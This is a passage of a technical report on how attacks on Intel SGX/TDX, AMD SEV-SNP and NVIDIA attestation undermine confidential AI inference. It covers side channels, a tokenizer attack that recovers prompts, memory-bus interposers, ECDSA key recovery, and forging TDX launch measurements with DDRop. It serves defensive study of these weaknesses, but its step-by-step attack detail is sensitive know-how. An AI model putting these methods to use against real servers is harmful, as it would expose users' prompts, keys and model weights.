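In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) found a flaw that attackers could exploit without a side channel. Each processor core has a controller for interrupts, the signals that make it stop and deal with an event. The controller's registers have undefined gaps between them, and reading a gap returned stale data that had recently passed between two caches, including data from enclaves. The researchers compare this to a program reading memory that nobody has wiped. They leaked about 335 bytes per second with a 92% success rate, and extracted SGX's sealing and attestation keys within seconds. The attack requires administrator rights,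 so it is not a serious threat to most computers, but the operator of an SGX server has those rights.

*Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) describes another speculative execution attack. The "gather" instruction collects values scattered through memory, and on many Intel processors it could briefly pick up stale data from other programs. Moghimi used it to steal an SGX sealing key, even with hyper-threading off and the latest microcode installed, the most secure configuration available. The sealing key protects the attestation key, so stealing it also undermines remote attestation. Intel says newer chips are unaffected, including Sapphire Rapids, the server generation that introduced TDX. Moghimi suspects this was a side effect of a redesign, not a deliberate security improvement.

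### Faults caused by lowering the voltage

Intel processors used to let privileged software adjust their voltage, mainly to save power. If the voltage is too low, some calculations give wrong results. Plundervolt, published in 2019, used this to attack enclaves. *SoK*, a 2022 survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues that is better known as SGX.Fail, explains that the attack made encryption instructions inside an enclave produce faulty output. Attackers could then compare the faulty output with correct output to recover the encryption key. Plundervolt could also disturb the two instructions that SGX uses to create local reports and derive keys, but the survey does not list attestation keys among the secrets the attack exposed.

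Intel's update disabled software control of the voltage, and a machine cannot get a fully trusted rating unless that control is off. PLATYPUS, a related attack from 2020, used the processor's power readings to infer keys, and Intel restricted access to those readings too.

Induced faults threaten correctness more directly than leaks do. Borrello and colleagues note that attackers have used wrong multiplication results to break the confidentiality and integrity of SGX. In principle, an operator could corrupt a model's answer this way while the measurements in the quote stayed correct.

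### Watching a confidential VM from outside

The host cannot read a TDX VM's memory directly, but it still decides when the VM runs and which memory the VM gets. *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX* (2024), a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, describes an attack called single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the VM after every instruction and takes a measurement each time. If a program does extra work for every 1 in a secret key, for example, these measurements can reveal the key.

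Attackers had already used single-stepping against SGX, so Intel built a countermeasure into TDX from the start. *TDXdown* (2024) explains that the countermeasure looks for suspicious interrupt patterns and switches to a prevention mode when it detects them. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the University of Lübeck found flaws that let them bypass the countermeasure. One of the researchers, Wilke, says a flaw in the detection step kept the prevention mode from activating.

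Intel released version 1.5.06 of the TDX module with a countermeasure that stopped every known single-stepping attack. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) then defeated it in *TDXploit*. They ran their own confidential VM on the same machine to work out the countermeasure's internal state, which let them predict and manipulate its behavior. They could then single-step another VM with over 99.99% accuracy, higher than attackers could achieve with no countermeasure. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds.

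The researchers tested *TDXploit* on ECDSA signatures in OpenSSL, a library that many servers use for TLS. The relay attacks depend on a TLS private key leaking from the VM, and this test suggests that one could leak without physical access or a bug in the server's software. In a second attack, they used the cache to detect which memory a VM was using. They recovered a full AES key from 8,986 encryptions, although they chose a version of AES that looks up values in tables and is known to be vulnerable to such attacks.

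The host can also watch memory in larger blocks, called pages. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on Flashbots' forum, takes an example from the original research on SGX. A program has one function that greets men and another that greets women, stored on different pages. The host makes both pages unavailable and waits to see which one the program tries to access.

An attack presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 applied this kind of observation to language models. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into fragments and looks up each one in a table, so the parts of memory it reads depend on the text. A malicious host running Intel TDX could monitor these reads and reliably reconstruct a user's prompt from a single trace. The researchers reported the attack to Intel, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies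 in November 2025.

For confidential inference, this is probably the most worrying software attack so far. The operator doesn't need to steal a key or forge anything, because the client sends the prompt to a genuine, correctly measured VM. The researchers suggest hiding the accesses with oblivious RAM, which adds memory accesses so that an observer can't tell which ones matter. This is slow, but tokenizing is a small part of inference, so the slowdown may be acceptable. They regard it as a short-term solution and want Intel to improve TDX itself.

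Intel has usually treated side channels as the software developer's responsibility. Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues quote its position on SGX: "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". But Intel has added some protection to TDX, such as the single-stepping countermeasure and restrictions on the host's access to page tables.

### Flaws in the TDX module

The TDX module is privileged software, and like other software it has bugs. Google and Intel found several vulnerabilities in version 1.0 when they reviewed it together in 2023. Microsoft and Intel later found several more in a review of version 1.5 that included its support for live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine. Google mentions both reviews in its own later review of version 1.5. Intel disclosed out-of-bounds reads and writes in February 2026, so such reviews had not caught every bug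 by then.

A serious flaw in the module could be as damaging as a stolen key. An attacker who controlled the module could presumably put the approved measurements into a report on other software and get the quoting enclave to sign it. But Intel can replace the module without changing the chip, and a verifier can check the quote to see whether the fix is installed.

### Which attacks return

| Attack | Was the attestation key exposed? | Processors affected | Repair |
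|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Yes | Skylake to Coffee Lake | Processor clears the first-level cache |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Not reported | Skylake to Ice Lake | Voltage control disabled |
| SGAxe (2020) | Yes | Skylake to Whiskey Lake | Microcode |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Yes | Ice Lake, Rocket Lake, Alder Lake | Microcode |
| Downfall (2023) | Its sealing key was | Skylake to Tiger Lake, and many Xeons | Microcode |
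| TDXdown (2024) | Not reported | Processors with TDX | TDX module 1.5.06 |
| TDXploit (2025) | Not reported | TDX with module 1.5.06 | Authors called for further protection |

Intel has been fairly good at closing individual leaks, but new chips have often had new ones. Ice Lake processors resist Foreshadow and the flaw behind SGAxe, but ÆPIC Leak worked on them and not on the older chips. In a table of affected processors, Intel (2025) lists later flaws that resemble the old ones. One exposes stale data from registers, and Intel describes another as a derivative of the power-reading problem.

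Attacks that watch a program's behaviour are more persistent because they exploit hardware that the host and the protected software share. Fixing most of those in the SGX.Fail survey is left to developers. The usual defence is constant-time code, in which neither the timing nor the memory locations accessed depend on secrets. This works for encryption, but van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found no adequate equivalent for programs in general and call this an open research problem. TDX has the same problem as SGX, and the 2026 attack on tokenizers shows that it affects AI services.

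### How TCB recovery works

Fixing a flaw that may have exposed attestation keys is not enough, because any keys attackers have already taken still work. Intel replaces the keys through a procedure called TCB recovery. Suppose vulnerable machines report security version 12 for the faulty component.

1. Intel writes new microcode or another corrected component. For SGX, board makers include the microcode in updates to the BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware, since SGX does not trust the operating system to install it. The operator installs the update and restarts the machine.
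2. The corrected component reports version 13.
3. The processor derives a new PCK and new sealing keys. A thief who has only the old PCK cannot calculate the new one.
4. Intel issues a certificate for the new PCK that lists version 13, and the PCE uses this key to certify the attestation key again.
5. Intel publishes TCB information that requires version 13 for UpToDate status. Machines at version 12 become OutOfDate.
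6. Verifiers download this information and start refusing OutOfDate machines.

Only the last step stops the thief. Forged quotes signed with the old key still come with a valid certificate. But that certificate lists version 12, and the thief cannot change it without invalidating Intel's signature. A verifier cannot tell these forgeries from quotes from an honest machine that has not been updated, so it has to refuse both.

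Intel can also revoke a single machine's certificate if it learns of a theft. Under EPID, checking a signature took longer as the list of revoked machines grew. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues calculated that an attacker who published about 720,000 keys from one group could make each attestation in that group take about an hour, at an estimated cost of $36 million. DCAP verifiers look up certificates in a list, so this attack should not apply to them.

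TCB recovery has other limits. It achieves little if attackers can repeat the theft on an updated machine, as SGAxe did. It also depends on the fused secrets remaining secret. In March 2026, a researcher extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost PC processors, and no update can change a key fused into the chip. Microcode also cannot stop the physical attacks that read keys from the memory bus.

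### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

SGX.Fail measured how this procedure worked in practice. ÆPIC Leak, its exploit code and a related group of flaws were public on 9 August 2022. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted. Intel had planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after disclosure. After the researchers contacted Intel, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022, or to January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops.

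*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website, explains that Intel's service may keep accepting unpatched devices to give vendors time to update them. To find out how long updates take, the researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six major manufacturers. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were a product's first fix for one of six serious SGX flaws.

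The median delay after disclosure ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and a typical manufacturer took 52 days. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix and record when an update became available, not when anyone installed it. The researchers cite a separate study of ordinary software in which 78.8% of vulnerabilities had fixes available by the day of disclosure.

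### The secrets taken from two products

The researchers then tested two products that relied on SGX. The first was Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions and had a market value of about $150 million. The enclave on every node held the same master secret, which could decrypt everything. A new node received a copy if it passed attestation.

The researchers bought an HPE server with a Rocket Lake processor, which was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak but still rated as trusted. They joined the network by following its public instructions, received the master secret in their enclave, and extracted both the secret and the server's attestation key. With the master secret, they could have read every user's balance and transfer history back to the start of the current chain. They decrypted only their own transactions on the main network, and later destroyed their copy of its secret.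 The secret did not let them steal funds in general, because the network did not rely on SGX to keep its records correct.

They told the developers on 1 October 2022, and the network stopped registering new nodes on 4 October. By then, eight weeks had passed since the public disclosure. In that time, anyone with a suitable PC could have joined and saved an encrypted copy of the secret, then extracted the secret at any later date. The developers estimated that 4% of nodes were potentially vulnerable, but this does not count attackers who obtained a copy without registering. The developers planned to switch the network to a new secret, which would protect only later transactions.

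An AI company's key server could fail in much the same way. A single vulnerable machine that passes attestation could leak a model's weights, and changing the key afterwards wouldn't undo the leak.

The second product was CyberLink's PowerDVD, which used SGX to protect the keys for ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs. PowerDVD accepted machines that Intel rated as out of date. The researchers used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to take the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX and signed false quotes for it with a Python script. CyberLink's server accepted the quotes and sent the disc keys. The researchers then played a disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

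### Cutting customers off or accepting forgeries

CyberLink understandably accepted old machines, since refusing them would have driven away many of its customers. Few people will update their BIOS to watch a film, and some cannot because the manufacturer never released a fix. But accepting these machines meant that SGX gave little protection against anyone willing to use a published attack. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues expected PowerDVD to go on accepting them.

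Intel faces the same conflict on a larger scale. If it changes the status of a whole processor generation on the day a flaw becomes public, every verifier that requires UpToDate will reject honest operators who have had no chance to install the fix. If it waits, the same verifiers will accept quotes forged with stolen keys.

Intel now lets each verifier choose whether to use the early edition of its TCB information. That edition was already available when Downfall became public in August 2023, but at first a request returned the old information if it gave the processor's code in capital letters instead of lower case.

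A verifier that uses the default edition still waits up to 12 months, about seven times the median delay that SGX.Fail found for BIOS updates. This seems too long for confidential inference. Inference services run in data centres with professional staff, who can update servers much more easily than home PC owners can and often get advance notice of a flaw. An operator may still need a few weeks to test an update and restart servers, and a small provider may depend on a slow board maker. A client could allow for this by using the early edition with a short grace period for serious flaws.

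Verifiers can refuse vulnerable machines without waiting for Intel. Secret Network began to do so while Intel still rated the machines as trusted. It identified them by a group number in their attestation reports, which revealed the processor type and microcode version. A DCAP verifier can do something similar with the version numbers in the PCK certificate. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advise developers to plan, before the next flaw, how to refuse affected machines on the day of disclosure and how to replace any secrets those machines already hold.

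### NVIDIA's shorter record

No one seems to have published a software attack that extracts an attestation key from an NVIDIA GPU. Gu and colleagues compiled a short list of GPU flaws, which is the closest equivalent to the long series of attacks on SGX. The flaws include side channels through caches and electromagnetic emissions, weak isolation between users who share a GPU, and a way to inject code. Most of these attacks require direct access to the same GPU as the victim. Confidential mode normally prevents this by assigning the GPU to a single VM, so the attacks matter mainly if someone has already broken into that VM.

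The lack of a key extraction from NVIDIA's hardware is weak evidence that its design is stronger than Intel's. SGX reached the market in 2015, and many researchers studied it on cheap laptops before Foreshadow came three years later. NVIDIA's confidential mode is newer, runs on expensive data-centre hardware, and is harder to study because its firmware is closed.

Most of the attacks on Intel's keys relied on the quoting enclave sharing processor cores with the operator's software. The GPU has a separate security processor, so the same methods probably would not work against it. That processor could still have other flaws, and few outsiders have been in a position to look for them.

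## Reading keys off the memory bus

An Intel processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules so that someone tapping the wiring can't read it. But an observer can still see when the same value appears twice at the same memory address. In autumn 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to exploit this weakness and extract attestation keys from Intel servers. Intel cannot fix the weakness with an update.

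### Why server processors encrypt memory deterministically

Early SGX processors encrypted a small region of memory. *TEE Anchor* explains that an input to the encryption, called the tweak, changed on every write, so the same value gave a different ciphertext each time. The processor tracked these changes with a tree of counters in memory and stored the top level inside the chip, where nobody could alter it. The tree also let the processor detect altered data (integrity protection) and old data that somebody had restored (replay protection).

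Four Intel engineers explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) why the company dropped the tree from its servers. The tree's levels took up memory, and fetching them used memory bandwidth. That overhead was tolerable for a password manager, but customers had started putting whole applications into enclaves.

Each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Chuang and colleagues put the older design's limit at 512 MB, while Intel gives 256 MB for its older Xeons. Newer two-processor servers can protect 1 TB. Extending the tree from either limit to 1 TB would have taken four more levels, unless Intel had also made room for more counters on the chip.

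Intel switched to a standard method called AES-XTS with its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. AES-XTS uses the data's physical address as its tweak, so the same plaintext at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. This deterministic encryption needs no counters, so it adds only a small delay to each memory access. TDX uses AES-XTS too, and AMD's confidential VMs also encrypt memory deterministically.

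In a paper Intel first published in 2021, Johnson and colleagues say the new design matches the old one against software attacks but lacks integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. They say it keeps data confidential from a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and not while the data is changing. That covers a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not an operator who records a running machine for an hour.

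Intel's later documents are less consistent. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) rates confidentiality under physical attack as "Partial". But in a support article last reviewed in June 2026, Intel describes SGX memory on current Xeons as "integrity-protected" without mentioning that this protection does not hold against physical attacks.

Deterministic encryption may not be the only way to protect a large memory. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes a design that restores replay protection by letting the processor use data before it has finished checking them. The paper reports that the design is 10% faster than the nearest alternative, but it would require new chips.

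### From repeated ciphertexts to a private key

Intel's technical paper compares AES-XTS to a codebook. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and an observer who cannot decrypt a block can still recognise its ciphertext when it reappears at the same address. If the observer works out which plaintext that ciphertext stands for, they can read the value every time it appears there.

This is enough to break ECDSA, the algorithm used to sign Intel's quotes. For each signature, the signer picks a secret random number *k* and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, programs usually calculate a table of small multiples of that point first, then split *k* into chunks of a few bits and use each chunk to look up one entry.

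Careful programmers write this step as constant-time code, which defeats the usual side channels. But the program still copies the selected entry into working memory, and the encrypted copy looks the same whenever the program selects the same entry. An attacker who knows how each entry looks when encrypted at that address can read off the chunks one by one. The Hacker News (2025) explains in an article on the first of the two attacks that deterministic encryption lets an attacker get around constant-time code.

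If *k* is 5, or 0101 in binary, the program splits it into two-bit chunks, 01 and 01, and reads entry 1 of the table twice. The attacker sees the same ciphertext twice, recognises it as entry 1, and calculates *k* = 1 × 4 + 1 = 5. A real *k* has about 256 bits, far too many to guess, but if the program uses four-bit chunks, the attacker only has to identify 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries.

The private key *d* follows from *k* by school algebra. Rearranging the ECDSA equation, s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n), gives

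d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

A quote contains *r*, *s* and the data whose hash is *h*, and *n* is public, so *k* is the only missing number.

With toy values *n* = 19, *r* = 9, *h* = 4, *k* = 5 and *s* = 2, the top of the fraction is 2 × 5 − 4 = 6. Dividing by 9 modulo 19 means multiplying by 17, because 9 × 17 = 153, which is 1 modulo 19. So *d* is 6 × 17 = 102 modulo 19, which is 7. As a check, *h* + *r* × *d* is 4 + 9 × 7 = 67, which is 10 modulo 19, and 10 / 5 = 2, which matches *s*.

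One signature is therefore enough. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching the server sign a single quote.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers had tapped memory buses before. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out what an enclave was doing from the memory addresses it used, which the processor does not encrypt (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work put the cost of the equipment for this at about $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

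Two attacks by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company undercut that argument. Both use an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and both require control of the server's operating system, which an operator normally has.

**WireTap**, published in September 2025, worked on third-generation Xeons with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted the attestation key that signs SGX quotes. The extraction took about 45 minutes, according to a summary of that article. The researchers then forged quotes to obtain the encryption keys of two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, which could decrypt contract data across each network.

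**TEE.fail** followed in October and extended the attack to DDR5 memory, which current servers use, and therefore to TDX. This time the researchers took the PCK, which is more useful to a forger because it can certify any number of new attestation keys. They read it from Intel's PCE, so they did not have to break into a confidential VM.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
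| Processors attacked | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 EPYC |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Reported time | About 45 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Intel technologies broken | SGX | SGX and TDX |
| Intel key extracted | Attestation key | PCK |

The three-minute figure comes from a news article that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. It presumably leaves out the time to install the equipment and prepare the server. In its notice about the attack, Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected.

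Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a server with UpToDate status and used it to certify their own attestation keys. They could then use an unprotected computer to sign any SGX or TDX quote they liked. They believe theirs was the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a fully trusted TDX system.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside an AMD confidential VM, even though OpenSSL's ECDSA code is constant-time. On AMD's newest processors, a feature called Ciphertext Hiding stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. Intel does something similar by returning a fixed pattern to outside software. Neither measure stops an attacker from reading the ciphertext off the memory bus.

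Web servers use OpenSSL to sign TLS handshakes, so the same method could expose an inference service's TLS private key. The relay attacks on attested TLS require that key.

Prompts are probably harder to read this way. A 16-byte block of ordinary text has too many possible values to list, and a server may write a given prompt to a given address only once. But an attacker who can forge a quote doesn't need to read prompts from memory.

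### An AI service with no TEE behind it

Chuang and colleagues tried their forged quotes on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running packaged programs in TDX with few changes. The two dstack applications they chose were a front end for a large language model and a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its results.

The attackers first forged a TDX quote with the measurements the verifier expected, so the approved software appeared to be running in a confidential VM. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as if it described their own GPU. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

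The researchers did not need an NVIDIA key for this, because the forged quote was the only evidence linking the GPU to the VM. An attacker would still need a report from a real GPU for each new nonce, but could presumably rent the GPU from a cloud company.

The attack breaks confidentiality and correctness. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers: "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output". An operator could log every prompt and use a cheaper model to answer than the one the customer paid for. The customer's software would still report that a protected GPU was running the right code.

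The researchers also tested two blockchain systems. One of them, BuilderNet, uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets, see users' pending transactions and trade ahead of them without being detected.

The other was Secret Network, which had already lost its master key to researchers twice, through a software attack in 2022 and through WireTap's forged quotes. This time, without forging anything, they read one node's private key off the memory bus while its enclave was using it, then used that key to obtain the master key that all the nodes share. So even if Intel protected its own attestation keys, an attacker could still go after the application's own keys, and an AI company's key for decrypting model weights would be an obvious target.

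The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because an operator attacking its own server doesn't need to break in, and a forged quote looks like a genuine one.

### Why an update cannot fix it

TCB recovery, Intel's usual response to a leaked key, does not help here because the processor would encrypt the new PCK in the same way, so the attacker could extract it too. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine, and they therefore expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

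Some Xeons have an optional mode that stores a short check value with each piece of data. In its statement on WireTap, Intel (2025) recommends this mode against a different kind of attack, in which an interposer redirects memory accesses. The mode does not help against an attacker who only observes memory traffic, because the encryption remains deterministic. In its technical paper, Intel still rates confidentiality as "Partial" with the mode on.

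Programmers can add randomness to the data themselves. According to Intel's paper, a random value added once only enlarges the attacker's dictionary, so the program has to change the value on every write, which takes extra storage. A news report quoted in the comments on Schneier's post describes one version that adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, doubling the memory needed. This is probably practical for a small enclave that signs quotes, but not for a model with hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

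A full repair needs new hardware. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for that hardware is not realistic as of 2026, partly because Intel discontinued the older, resistant design for performance reasons. Even if new hardware arrives, servers now in data centres will probably stay in use for years.

### Whether "out of scope" is a fair answer

Intel says in its notice on TEE.fail that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. For WireTap, it declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, because it had never claimed that this encryption offered more than limited confidentiality against physical attackers. AMD gives a similar answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations.

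SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports advisories from both companies but mentions none from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's GPU attestation fails along with Intel's, even though NVIDIA's keys did not leak. NVIDIA's H100 white paper also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

Schneier, a security expert, rejects the vendors' position. He writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a commenter on his post, replies that TEEs mainly protect against malicious software on the same machine and provide evidence of which code is running. Stubbs argues that a processor can hardly defend a whole server against physical attack, because that would require tamper-resistant casing like that of the modules banks use to store keys.

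Stubbs has a point about what the technology can do. An attacker who has to install hardware in a particular server has a much harder task than one who needs only an administrator's password. At a large cloud company, the technicians who can open a rack are often not the people who control its software. A TEE that stops only software attacks still prevents most of the people who could otherwise read a prompt from doing so.

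Intel also published the limits four years before WireTap, but its descriptions invite customers to expect more protection. Johnson and colleagues open their paper with what cloud companies would like to tell customers, including "you don't have to trust us". Intel's 2026 paper defines TDX as protecting VMs from the "cloud administrator", but TDX does not protect them from an administrator who can reach the memory modules.

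The exclusion therefore describes the chips fairly, but it is little help to a client who has been promised protection from the operator. The services that make this promise bear much of the responsibility. Chuang and colleagues point out that the vendors designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. An inference provider that owns its servers and says that even its staff cannot read prompts has the same problem.

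Intel advises that clients "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", but an ordinary attestation quote does not contain that information. Since the disclosure, several blockchain projects have begun to check which cloud or individual processor they are dealing with.

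## Forging state by tampering with memory

WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus. An attacker who can also change what reaches the memory modules can make the processor act on false data without knowing any key. In September 2026, researchers used this method to make an up-to-date Intel TDX system attest their own VM as if it were a trusted one.

### Old data that still decrypts

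Suppose a program in a confidential VM keeps a customer's access setting at one address in memory, and writes to that address twice:

1. It writes "allow". The processor encrypts this and stores ciphertext A.
2. The customer's subscription ends, and the program writes "deny". Ciphertext B replaces A.

Suppose the processor writes "allow" to a memory address, stored as ciphertext A, and then overwrites it with "deny", stored as ciphertext B. The next read should return "deny". But if an attacker has copied A and puts it back after the second write, the processor decrypts A and returns "allow". This is a replay attack. The attacker can get the same result by stopping B from reaching the memory module. In both cases A decrypts correctly, because the processor encrypted it for that address with the same key.

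Freshness is the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. TDX, SGX on current servers and AMD's SEV-SNP all lack it. Storing a check value beside each piece of data doesn't provide it, because an attacker can replay the old data and its old check value together, and the two still match. To detect the replay, the processor has to keep a record of the latest write somewhere the attacker can't reach.

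### Two addresses for one place in memory

The processor stops the host's software from writing to a confidential VM's memory. Aliasing bypasses this protection by mapping a second, unprotected address to the same memory cells.

BadRAM, published in December 2024, altered the small chip on a memory module that reports the module's size when the machine starts, so that the module appeared larger than it was. The extra addresses had no cells of their own, so they led to cells already in use. The attack works on DDR4 and DDR5 memory, according to TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying that less than $10 of equipment let them fake SEV-SNP attestation reports and insert backdoors into protected VMs. Tyson points out in *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using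 a Raspberry Pi Pico* that SGX already had countermeasures.

AMD fixed this vulnerability. Its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors and recommends memory modules that lock the chip. An administrator could rewrite an unlocked chip from software, without physical access, which is probably why AMD did not dismiss the attack as out of scope.

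A processor can check for aliases at startup, but the same research group then built an interposer that creates them only after the check. Their attack, Battering RAM (2025), cost under $50 and worked on DDR4. The interposer passes signals through unchanged during startup, then redirects protected addresses "with just a flip of a switch" (the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Keysight's *Security Highlight* explains that a microcontroller grounds two of the bus's address lines, so that two addresses reach the same cell.

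On SGX, the researchers moved ciphertext from a victim's enclave into one they controlled, and the processor decrypted it for them. On SEV-SNP, they recorded a legitimate VM's encrypted launch digest, AMD's counterpart to Intel's MRTD, and replayed it while a malicious VM was starting. AMD's security processor then attested that the malicious VM was the legitimate one.

The researchers could not test TDX, because TDX servers use DDR5. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the researchers expected a more advanced interposer to work on DDR5 too.

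### A board that makes writes disappear

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that discards writes to DDR5 memory. The team comes from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, and several members also worked on Battering RAM. The Hacker News (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

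DDR5's redesigned command bus makes aliasing impractical, so DDRop exploits DDR5's error handling instead. A memory module checks the parity of each command, meaning whether its bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If the parity is wrong, the module ignores the command and sends an alert to the processor on a separate wire. DDRop causes a parity error in a write command and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

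The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, not counting labour or research. The board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers, such as the one in TEE.fail, had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues have also published the circuit diagrams, board files and firmware, so another attacker would not have to repeat the design work.

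DDRop also requires control of the host's BIOS and its operating system or hypervisor, which an operator already has. After one visit to install the board, the attacker can do everything else from software.

| Attack | How it deceives the processor | Cost of parts | Memory | Attestation forged on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | False module size | Under $10 | DDR4, DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirected addresses | Under $50 | DDR4 | AMD SEV-SNP |
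| DDRop (2026) | Dropped writes | $159 | DDR5 | Intel TDX |

### From one dropped write to all of memory

A page table maps a VM's addresses to physical memory, so whoever can edit it controls which memory the VM can reach. In TDX, the TDX module, not the hypervisor, therefore manages these tables, and the processor encrypts each VM's tables with that VM's key.

The hypervisor still supplies the memory for a new table, and DDRop exploits this step:

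1. The attacker starts a confidential VM of its own on the server.
2. The attacker prepares a page of memory whose ciphertext will decrypt, under that VM's key, into page-table entries of the attacker's choosing. This is presumably easy, since the VM can write whatever it likes under its own key.
3. The hypervisor offers this page to the TDX module as a new page table.
4. The module writes empty entries over the page to clear it, and the interposer drops those writes.
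5. The processor reads the page, decrypts the old contents and treats them as valid entries.

The attacker's VM can now map its own memory onto any physical address in the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time and requires no bug in the victim's software.

An attacker whose VM reaches another VM's memory would see only noise, because each VM has its own encryption key. What the attacker can do next depends on which of two integrity modes the server uses.

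TDX uses **logical integrity** by default. The processor marks whether each piece of memory belongs to TDX, which keeps the host's ordinary software out of TDX memory. The mark doesn't show which VM the memory belongs to, so one confidential VM with false page tables can overwrite another's memory.

**Cryptographic integrity** is an optional, stronger protection. The processor also stores a check value that it calculates with the VM's key. If one VM overwrites another's memory, the check fails when the victim next reads that memory. Data that a VM writes under its own key passes the check.

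### Turning on debug mode in a victim's VM

The attack in the first TDX case study targets somebody else's VM and works only under logical integrity. TDX keeps a control structure in memory for each VM, and one bit in it controls whether debugging is on. Debugging is off in production, so the hypervisor cannot use TDX's debugging interface to read the VM's memory.

The attacker's VM overwrites the part of the victim's control structure that contains this bit. The processor encrypts the new data with the attacker's key, but the TDX module later decrypts it with the victim's, so the result is effectively random. Each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs two on average and succeeds within five about 97% of the time.

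Once the bit is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext through the debugging interface. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, which it captured beforehand. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status is unchanged.

A client that checks the debug setting in a quote is unlikely to catch this, because debugging is off before and after the copy. More frequent attestation would help only if a quote were generated during the attack, but the operator could delay the request or drop the quote.

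### Overwriting a launch measurement

The attack in the second case study works in both modes, and it matters more for a client who distrusts the operator. The attacker starts its own VM rather than touching anyone else's, runs whatever it likes there, and changes what TDX has recorded about that VM.

That VM's control structure contains MRTD, the measurement of its initial contents. The processor encrypts this structure with the VM's own key, so the false page tables let the attacker read and write it as plaintext. The attacker replaces MRTD with the value for a legitimate service, and the processor calculates a correct check value for the altered data because it uses the right key. When the VM requests an attestation report, the TDX module returns a valid one containing the false measurement.

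De Meulemeester and colleagues describe forging MRTD. A careful client also checks the runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, but these probably offer little protection here because malicious firmware can fill them with false entries, and MRTD is the measurement that would normally expose such firmware.

In the earlier worked example, an operator booted a VM with a program that logged every prompt, and the client rejected the quote because RTMR2 began with 5d08 instead of b7e3. With DDRop, the same operator could use firmware that records the approved hashes and then overwrite MRTD with the expected value, 4f1a, so that all nine steps of the client's check would pass.

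### A false statement under an intact key

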